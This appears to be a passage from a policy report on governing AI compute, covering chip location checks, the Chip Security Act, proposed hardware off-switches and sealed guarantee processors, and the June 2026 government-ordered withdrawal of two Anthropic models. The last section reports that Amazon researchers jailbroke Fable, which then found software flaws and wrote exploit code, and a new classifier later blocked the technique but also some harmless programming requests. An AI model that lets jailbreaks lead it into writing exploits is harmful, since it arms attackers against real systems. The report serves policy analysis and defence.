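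This works only while the key stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key. The cheap computer in Singapore could then sign on behalf of a chip anywhere. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and in small-scale tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Telling millions of chips apart would be much harder, especially as they age.

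Fleet Intelligence relies on a form of attestation that Nvidia supports only for its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. But researchers have demonstrated location checks on the older H100, as Transformer reported, so the restriction may come more from Nvidia's software than from the hardware.

Smugglers are unlikely to install Fleet Intelligence, so the check works mostly by showing which chips are missing. If a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 respond from its data centre, it has to explain what happened to the other 3,000. The explanation might be innocent, since chips also stop responding when they break or staff switch them off. If 1 percent of a million exported chips were not responding for such reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

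### What CSET found

In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assessed whether location verification was worth having. The paper checked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating chips remotely were not secure enough, and some had other faults.

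They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The result therefore probably doesn't hinge on one optimistic assumption about costs, though it depends on how well the simulations represent smugglers, whose numbers and methods are largely unknown. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to follow up the leads.

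CSET expects the system to help BIS by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET also warns of serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

Earlier cost estimates from IAPS were more optimistic. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and investigating the leads would cost extra. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that a *Financial Times* investigation found had reached China in three months.

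CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to impose one. It says a single organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, it also wants an independent body certified by BIS to operate the servers. Nvidia manages the Fleet Intelligence service itself, and would have to help expose its own customers.

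### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its requirement at any time, and the requirement doesn't bind other chip designers. The Chip Security Act would put location verification into American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties, including Representative Bill Foster, introduced a version in the House. The act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

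That July, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking requirements, which they called "burdensome". They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, and warned that the measures could cost too much and still fail.

Nvidia was less doubtful in private, telling Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report cited by Newsroom America. This account is easy to believe, since Nvidia already had a product that could estimate where chips were. It weakens the industry's doubts about feasibility but doesn't resolve the objection about cost.

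The committee approved an amended version of the bill in March 2026. It lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the audits would suit data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

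Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act's "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or on short notice. The act's wording doesn't prohibit surprise audits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines, which are longer than in the original bill:

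| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

In the slowest case, stronger mechanisms would become mandatory about four years after enactment, if at all. The Commerce Department may act sooner, but a law passed in December 2026 with these deadlines might not affect exported chips until December 2027. That delay is long for AI development, but it gives companies time to find security flaws before every exported chip depends on the system.

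The bill advanced quickly at the end of 2026, as Congress investigated how Nvidia's chips had reached China. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). One is the Chip Security Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Another is the MATCH Act, which targets the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. As of 9 December, the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

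### What tracking could do in an AI emergency

A reliable record of chip locations would save time in an emergency. If a dangerous AI system were running on rented chips in several countries, officials could use the record to decide which governments, cloud companies and grid operators to call.

Location records could also support an agreement to pause AI development. The March version of the Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. If a country declared a site with 50,000 chips and agreed not to move them, but only 48,000 responded to a location check, inspectors would know to ask about the other 2,000. Two thousand chips are far fewer than a leading developer would normally want for a new model, but perhaps enough to run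 several existing ones.

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on workload and power use, which could help show that a cluster was idle. But the program runs on the customer's own servers, so a customer might falsify the readings. Verifying a pause would therefore also require inspections or tamper-resistant hardware.

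Coverage is another weakness. Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, and the Act applies to exported chips, so neither would cover American developers training their most advanced models at home. Chips made by Chinese companies would also be outside the system. One-sided tracking suits export control, but China would hardly accept it as evidence that American companies had paused. A treaty would need equivalent checks on both sides, probably run by an organisation that neither side controlled.

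A chip that fails a location check keeps running. This default makes sense for a monitoring tool, since a broken cable would otherwise shut down a customer's business. To stop the chip, someone would have to persuade its owner, cut its power or use a built-in off-switch, if it had one. None of these is easy if the chip is in a country that refuses to cooperate.

The lack of a stop command also makes location tracking less dangerous, because an intruder who took over the tracking servers couldn't use them to halt anything. The intruder could still steal a map of the world's AI chips, which would help a saboteur or a hostile army choose targets. They might also wreck an agreement to pause by making it look as if a rival had secretly moved its chips.

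### Widening of purpose after adoption

People accepted Fleet Intelligence as a way to look after their chips, and Nvidia now plans to use it to help enforce export controls. This *widening of purpose after adoption* is often called function creep.

The main argument for using Nvidia's monitoring software to track chips is speed. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years, according to critics of the Chip Security Act's original deadline. The keys needed for location checks are already inside Nvidia's processors, and some customers already run the software. Using it also spares customers from installing a second tool. Since the software remains useful for maintenance, staff will probably notice if it stops working.

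The main argument against using monitoring software to track chips in an emergency is that customers may stop trusting it for routine monitoring. In 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). If foreign buyers see every maintenance program as a possible means of control, they might refuse to install the software, or might switch to Chinese designers such as Huawei. Tracking would then cover fewer chips in an emergency. China has its own reasons for promoting domestic chips, so its reaction is weak evidence of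 what buyers elsewhere will do.

Nvidia's change is less of a betrayal than Singapore's change to TraceTogether, which broke an explicit government promise. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's software could help locate chips, so neoclouds had some warning. A company buying new chips can also consider the requirement before it signs, as an airline does when it joins the reserve fleet, but a neocloud already built on Nvidia chips has much less choice.

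Settling the limits in advance would be fairer. A contract or law could state which data the authorities may see, and require new consent or legislation for any further use. BIS needs to know where each chip is, but not how hard a customer's chips are working. If a later treaty required workload data, governments could negotiate for it openly.

The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches is a limit of this kind, because it reassures buyers that a system for locating their chips won't be used under the same law to disable them. It also means a government would need separate legal authority, and probably different hardware, to disable chips remotely in an emergency.

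## Proposals for off-switches and usage rules built into AI chips

Monitoring software can show that an AI chip has gone missing, but it can't stop it from working. In 2025, researchers proposed several kinds of hardware that could. Some designs would let a chip run only while somebody kept renewing its permission. Others could also enforce rules that rival countries had agreed on, or give each country evidence of how the owner had used the chip. None of the three designs described here has reached commercial production.

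All three can make a chip stop by default unless it regularly receives permission to keep working. A government can then stop a smuggled chip just by withholding permission. It can't reliably do this by sending an "off" command, because it may not know where the chip is, and the holder can disconnect it from the internet.

### The soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, proposed a global "soft pause" button for AI hardware in his January 2025 essay *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. According to Bitcoinist, the button was a fallback for use if liability rules for AI companies and their customers proved too weak.

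The aim was to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. According to Windows Central, Buterin thought a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of less urgent work.

Under one proposal, manufacturers would fit each industrial-scale AI machine with a small security chip. Every week, three major international bodies would each sign a message allowing another week of operation. The machine's operator would pass the signatures to the chip, which would check them. If any were missing, the machine would stop. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

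The signatures would not name any particular machine, so one set would work for every machine in the world. The signers therefore couldn't halt one country's data centres, or a single dangerous system, without halting all the others. A halt could also take up to a week to start, which is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

A critic called the plan naive without military enforcement and thought such enforcement would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult, according to Coinlive.

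### How many signatures to require

Requiring all three signatures gives each body a veto over the world's AI compute. It also means that a single missed signature stops everything. Suppose that each body independently misses a week with probability 1 percent, perhaps because of a technical fault or a dispute over its budget. The chance that at least one of them misses a given week is:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

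So the machines would stop by accident in about 3 percent of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. If two signatures were enough, the machines would stop only when at least two bodies missed the same week:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That happens about once in 64 years. Changing the rule also changes how many bodies it takes to order a pause, and how many secret signing keys a thief would need to keep the machines running during one:

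| Signatures needed to keep running | Accidental halts | Bodies that must agree to a pause | Keys needed to defeat a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | About 3% of weeks | One | Three |
| Two of three | Once in about 64 years | Two | Two |
| One of three | Once in about 19,000 years | Three | One |

The independence assumption is optimistic because a war or a large cyberattack could prevent several bodies from signing at once. A two-of-three rule would therefore probably fail more often than once in 64 years.

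A longer permission would also reduce accidental shutdowns. If the bodies signed every week but each set of signatures lasted two weeks, the machines would stop only after two failed rounds in a row. Even with all three signatures required, that would happen about once in 22 years. Each body would keep its veto, but a deliberate pause could take two weeks to start. For a pause meant to last a year or more, the extra week seems acceptable if it avoids a worldwide false activation every few months.

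### Off-switches spread across the chip

A single security chip is an obvious target for anyone who wants to remove the restriction. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small authorisation circuits, called security blocks, into the AI chip itself. Each block works independently:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve use.
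2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so an old licence has practically no chance of matching a new request. The block needs only the authoriser's public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret key.

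Each block controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's calculations go wrong if the blocks stop. Attackers would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas they usually need to find only one weakness in a system.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The more serious drawbacks are that the blocks complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

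The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. This prevents a thief from using weeks of permission left on a stolen chip, but every chip in a data centre would also need a new licence after a blackout. If the authoriser were offline too, a short power cut could cause a long shutdown. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection, and planning to send requests by satellite or carry them on storage devices. Long licences wouldn't help after a blackout, because the chips would have lost their allowance. A data centre would need either a reliable route to the authoriser or batteries that kept the blocks running.

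Unlike Buterin's signatures, these licences are specific to each chip. An authoriser could refuse to renew the licences of 10,000 stolen chips while all other chips kept working. This would also let a government punish a company or country it disliked. Petrie leaves open who should make these decisions, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

### A sealed processor that checks the rules

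An off-switch can stop a rival's chips, but it can't show what they did while running. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, are meant to do both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case that contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record the chip's work and sign statements about it. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently, but nobody can trigger this response remotely.

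Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. One of them trains a model on 20,000 sealed devices, each of which records at most 4 × 10²¹ calculations for the job, so the total is at most 8 × 10²⁵, which is under the limit. The devices can combine their records and give the other country a signed statement that the total was below 10²⁶, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. Exposure notification protected its users' privacy in a similar way.

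The statement covers only the sealed devices, so the other country would still need inspections, chip registers and intelligence work to check that nobody was training a larger model on ordinary chips elsewhere.

The same hardware could enforce a rule as well as check it. The guarantee processor might block training above the limit, or require a safety test before training continued. It could also keep a model from leaving the sealed devices, which would let a country use a rival's model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. But the processor can monitor only the computation, and some harmful uses involve the same computation as harmless ones. For example, a model searches for software flaws in much the same way whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

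### Who could change the rules

AI develops quickly, so usage rules built into AI chips would need updating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this could work. In the simplest arrangement, each major state or bloc has a signing key, and all of them must sign any new set of rules. The rules last for a limited time, such as three months, and a device locks down if it doesn't receive an update before they expire.

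This creates the same problem as the soft pause. If negotiations failed, every device would stop, and a state could refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a majority should be able to extend the existing rules. The system would then keep running during a disagreement, but changing the rules would still require everyone's consent.

If a single state could extend the rules, it might publicly agree to stricter ones and then secretly renew the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority of signers makes this harder, but if there are only three, two could threaten the third with a lockdown.

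Another possible default is a *baseline ruleset*, which would let expired devices do some approved work. For example, a data centre might keep running existing models that officials considered safe but not train new ones. A missed signature would then do much less damage to hospitals and banks. However, this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Everyday uses that could pay for the hardware

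Some parts of these designs would be useful even if nobody ever called a pause. AI companies want to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Chipmakers already sell *confidential computing*, an early version of what a guarantee processor would do. It encrypts data while a chip is using it and includes attestation.

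| Part of the design | Everyday function that might pay for it |
|---|---|
| Encryption and a sealed case | Protecting model weights and customers' data |
| Signed records of a chip's work | Showing regulators or customers that a company has followed the rules |
| Licences for individual chips | Disabling stolen chips, enforcing leases, selling extra features |
| One weekly permission for all machines | None |
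| Rules that need several governments' approval | None |

Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to activate extra features in processors, is a commercial precedent for chip licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that it resembles a RAND proposal in which an AI chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired.

The soft pause has no everyday function because its signatures are the same for every machine, so it can't disable a stolen chip without disabling all the others. In the model at the start of the report, its everyday benefit *b* is zero. The extra hardware might cost little if the chip could already check licences, but the owner would also take on the risk of a shutdown. Companies would therefore have little reason to accept a soft pause without a law, a subsidy or a condition attached to something they wanted.

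Export approval could encourage companies to adopt secure chips. Petrie and colleagues hoped that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which required strong protection for model weights at some overseas data centres, would do this. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework. However, the newer export licences that give cloud companies a reason to accept Nvidia's monitoring software could also encourage the use of secure chips, if officials approved exports of those chips more readily.

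Commercial demand might still produce hardware that is too weak for a treaty. A company protecting its model weights wants hardware that resists thieves and dishonest staff. Under a treaty, the attacker might be the owner of the chips, with a government's laboratories and years of physical access. Commercial hardware would give engineers useful experience, but they would have to strengthen it considerably for use in a treaty.

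### How long it would take to reach most chips

If only new chips have the feature, its coverage depends on how quickly they outnumber the old ones. Let *g* be the factor by which total compute grows each year, and suppose that all the old chips keep working. After *t* years:

share covered = 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ

If compute doubles every year, coverage reaches 90 percent after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6. Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

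| Assumption | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles yearly, old chips keep working | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold yearly, old chips keep working | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold yearly, every chip lasts four years | 2.2 years | 3.6 years |

Growth may not continue at this rate, and may already be slowing, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Still, past turnover suggests that the faster timetables are realistic. Epoch AI found that new flagship Nvidia chips have come to provide most of the total compute of the company's existing chips within three years.

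Coverage starts to grow only when factories begin shipping the new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these governance functions. At the current growth rate, coverage would therefore reach 90 percent about four to six and a half years after development began.

Even when 90 percent of the world's compute is covered, the uncovered 10 percent is as much as the whole world had when the new chips went on sale, assuming no old chips wear out. Developers who already have good AI models could do a great deal with that. A soft pause that left the old chips running would slow development. To bring development close to a halt, governments would also have to find and inspect the largest groups of old chips or buy them from their owners.

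Petrie has also proposed a faster route, which is to update the built-in software of some chips so that the security hardware they already have can enforce licensing. This might cover some existing chips if their owners installed the updates. It would be easier to defeat, because the licence check would be in one place instead of thousands.

### The mechanisms that treaties need are the least ready

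Ansari examined 20 ways of governing AI compute and rated how close each one was to practical use. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims about them, and seven enforce rules. Some have versions at different stages, but these examples show the overall pattern:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks by reply time, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
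| Needs research and development | Counting calculations on the chip, proving how a company trained a model, flexHEG, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are mainly in the bottom two rows. Most of the mechanisms that are ready help a government regulate companies within its own borders. Physical inspection is the only verification method Ansari rates as usable now, and inspectors can't watch every data centre continuously.

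The ratings are based on published research, so a chipmaker's private prototype would not have affected them. They measure only the readiness of the technology. Requiring signatures from several parties is a familiar technique in cryptography, but nobody has settled which governments or organisations would sign, what would happen if one failed to respond, or how they would keep their keys safe.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block that must resist a determined attacker. But even if each block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 percent of the H100's transistors. The larger concern is time, because requiring these features will become harder as China builds its own chip industry. Governments can do it relatively easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects this opportunity to last about as long as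 the technology takes to develop and spread.

Techniques for training models with little communication between chips could also weaken the approach. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on computers spread across continents. These models are much smaller than leading ones, but further progress would make scattered old chips more useful to someone evading a pause.

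### The dispute over kill switches

A Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions, and to reports that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It presented no technical evidence that the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way into it.

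In a statement that August, Nvidia argued against adding kill switches or backdoors to its chips, saying they would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that the police could listen to calls, but a researcher soon found a way to defeat that access. Nvidia also distinguished kill switches from functions for finding or erasing a lost phone, because the owner controls those.

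The Clipper chip is a better argument against secret access to data than against an openly declared off-switch, because the off-switch's licences do not by themselves let the authoriser read anything on the chip. The owner of a secure data centre that is cut off from the internet could still worry about the regular licence requests, since each would carry about 10 kilobytes out of the building. Inspectors would have to make sure that this data contained only random numbers.

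Nvidia's point about ownership is harder to answer. A lock that the owner controls can protect against theft but can't enforce a pause against the owner's wishes. A mandatory off-switch would have to give control to someone else, whom customers might not trust.

Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be fully public so that every country can study it, which might reduce the distrust. But a country would also need to know that the chips it received matched the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that international staff could watch the factories while laboratories take apart a random sample of devices. If the laboratories tested one in every 1,000 devices and a manufacturer had altered 1,000, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered device. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be more than 99 percent.

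Two countries that couldn't agree on one design could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would run only if both processors gave the same output. Neither country could then secretly permit a forbidden use. But either could stop the device by making its own processor give a different output, so each would have to trust the other not to cause a shutdown.

### Abuse by whoever holds the keys

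Thousands of security blocks make it hard to unlock a chip without a licence, but they don't protect against an authoriser that abuses its power. A country that depended on imported chips could lose much of its computing because of an unrelated trade dispute. Licences might run out within days, leaving chip owners little time to resist.

One safeguard is to let any one of several governments keep a chip running, as in the one-of-three rule in the signature example. Aarne and Petrie suggest this rule for operating licences, because a chip would then stop only if all the governments refused. It protects owners well, but a single government could block a pause that all the others considered urgent.

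A two-of-three rule is a compromise between these risks, but its value depends on who the signers are. Three bodies funded mainly by the same government would provide little more protection than one. Smaller countries might also object if only major powers were signers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller countries could share a signing key.

The authoriser could also lose its power if its signing keys were stolen or destroyed. A thief could license every chip, and destroying every copy of the keys, deliberately or by accident, would permanently disable them all. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate, and using different keys for different batches of chips. As with wiretapping functions, an attacker might also find it easier to deceive the people who approve requests than to break the cryptography.

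### Tampering

No chip can resist every attack by an owner with enough time and money, so the protection it needs depends on its purpose. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Unlocking a few in a laboratory would not help such a project much, and if each chip requires many difficult alterations, obeying the rules might be cheaper.

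Protecting a powerful model from theft is harder. If every sealed device that runs the model holds a complete copy, an attacker might need to break into only one. A large model usually runs on several devices, so the attacker would need to break into more, but still far fewer than it takes to train a new model.

Ansari proposes judging the hardware by whether tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses seals in a similar way. The seals can't physically prevent a government from diverting nuclear material, but inspectors who find a broken seal know something is wrong. Making tampering detectable is more realistic than making a chip tamper-proof, though it helps only if inspectors can reach the chips and other countries can respond in time.

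A software flaw could be worse than physical tampering, because anyone who found it might unlock many devices at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could make a system that enforces rules less stable than one that only checks compliance. A country that cheated could train AI models freely while its rivals' chips still enforced the rules.

### Compute growth shortens the time to respond

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when a country would gain by breaking an agreement. Give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *d* the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that a country wins if it is the first to cheat. Cooperation is worth more if:

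*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country should keep cooperating as long as cheating gives it less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Hardware that reveals cheating quickly keeps that chance low, because the other country can resume development before it has fallen far behind.

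That chance may change during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep installing new chips. If the country that is behind secretly restarts its research, it can use all the compute it has added since the pause began, so it reaches the leader's level sooner than if it had restarted at the beginning, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

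In Gan's example, cheating deters itself if the leader has at least a 32 percent chance of detecting it before the follower catches up. As the time to catch up gets shorter, monitoring must work faster to give the same chance:

| Months into the pause | Time needed to catch up | Slowest average detection time that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
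| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster monitoring costs more. The two countries in the example are willing to pay for an average detection time of 18 months, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubled, they would never sign. The result is a problem for the soft pause, which might last two years, and a bigger problem for longer-lasting proposals.

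Gan chose the numbers as an illustration, and some of them may make the deadline too early. For example, compute in the model doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold over a two-year pause. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, it would grow less than sevenfold. But 32 percent is only the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, which would probably be too great a risk for another government that believed its survival was at stake.

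Chips that verify compliance with an agreement could make monitoring cheaper. Chips that enforce a pause could do more, because a secret training run could not use new ones unless someone had broken their protections. The remaining danger would come from older chips and factories outside the agreement. Countries could reduce it by limiting chip production during the pause, which would slow the growth that gives a cheating country its advantage.

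## The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

AI chips don't yet have the proposed off-switches, but a company that runs an AI model for its customers can already withdraw it from every customer within hours. Anthropic did this with its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using them. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

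### How a company withdraws a model

Most people who use a leading AI model never have a copy of it. The model's developer keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents. A customer's app sends a prompt over the internet to the developer's gateway, software that checks the account, its usage limits and which model the customer wants. The gateway passes the prompt to a machine running that model and sends back the reply.

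Companies need these controls every day. They suspend accounts that don't pay or that break the rules, replace old models with new versions, and send requests back to an earlier version if a release is faulty. Staff can withdraw a model from everyone by setting the gateway to refuse all requests for it, without touching customers' devices. Other companies may have to act too, since Anthropic also sold Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

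None of this works on a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download such a model and run it without going through a gateway. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have, and stolen weights are just as hard to recall. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that U.S. export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading.

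### The events of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found *jailbreaks*, prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us*.

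The next day's events come mainly from a New York Times report, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026):

| Friday 12 June, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:15 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models |
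| 2:45 p.m. | The deadline passes while Anthropic is asking what the concern is |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| Late evening | Anthropic announces that it is cutting off both models for all customers |

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to supply either model anywhere outside the United States, or to foreign nationals inside it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The New York Times took it to include foreigners with green cards, which allow permanent residence, but the definition Commerce used excludes lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

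Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, who had recently left as the administration's AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the Times that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amodei may have been willing to talk but not to withdraw the model in the meantime. Politico reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow.

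Officials also told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before, but over a different matter. According to the White House, Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

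Accounts of the reason for the order differ too. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic said the report was about Fable. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. It is also unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

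### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account can reveal an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Location can mislead when people are abroad, as with a French engineer visiting California or an American in Paris. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees, or members of the public whom Anthropic knows nothing about.

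Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport, but the order took effect immediately. Leaving even a few foreigners connected might have exposed the company to penalties, so it disconnected everyone. In the 1:15 call, officials had demanded that Anthropic take the models down, and the order about foreigners had the same result.

To exclude one group quickly, a company must already have checked its customers' identities. That would make a future order less disruptive, but the company would have to hold identity documents for a very large number of people, even though no order would ever affect most of them. For business accounts, it could instead require the customer to do the checking.

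### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could move their work to an older one. Fable had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Still, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. The same order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year would do much more damage.

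Foreign politicians quickly saw the wider risk. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut it off. Other European politicians renewed their calls for AI models and data centres that their own countries control. If governments act on these calls, a future American order will stop fewer of the world's AI systems.

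### How access returned

On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives their number as more than 100 companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The public had been without Fable for almost 19 days, longer than the two weeks in Bove's headline.

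Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

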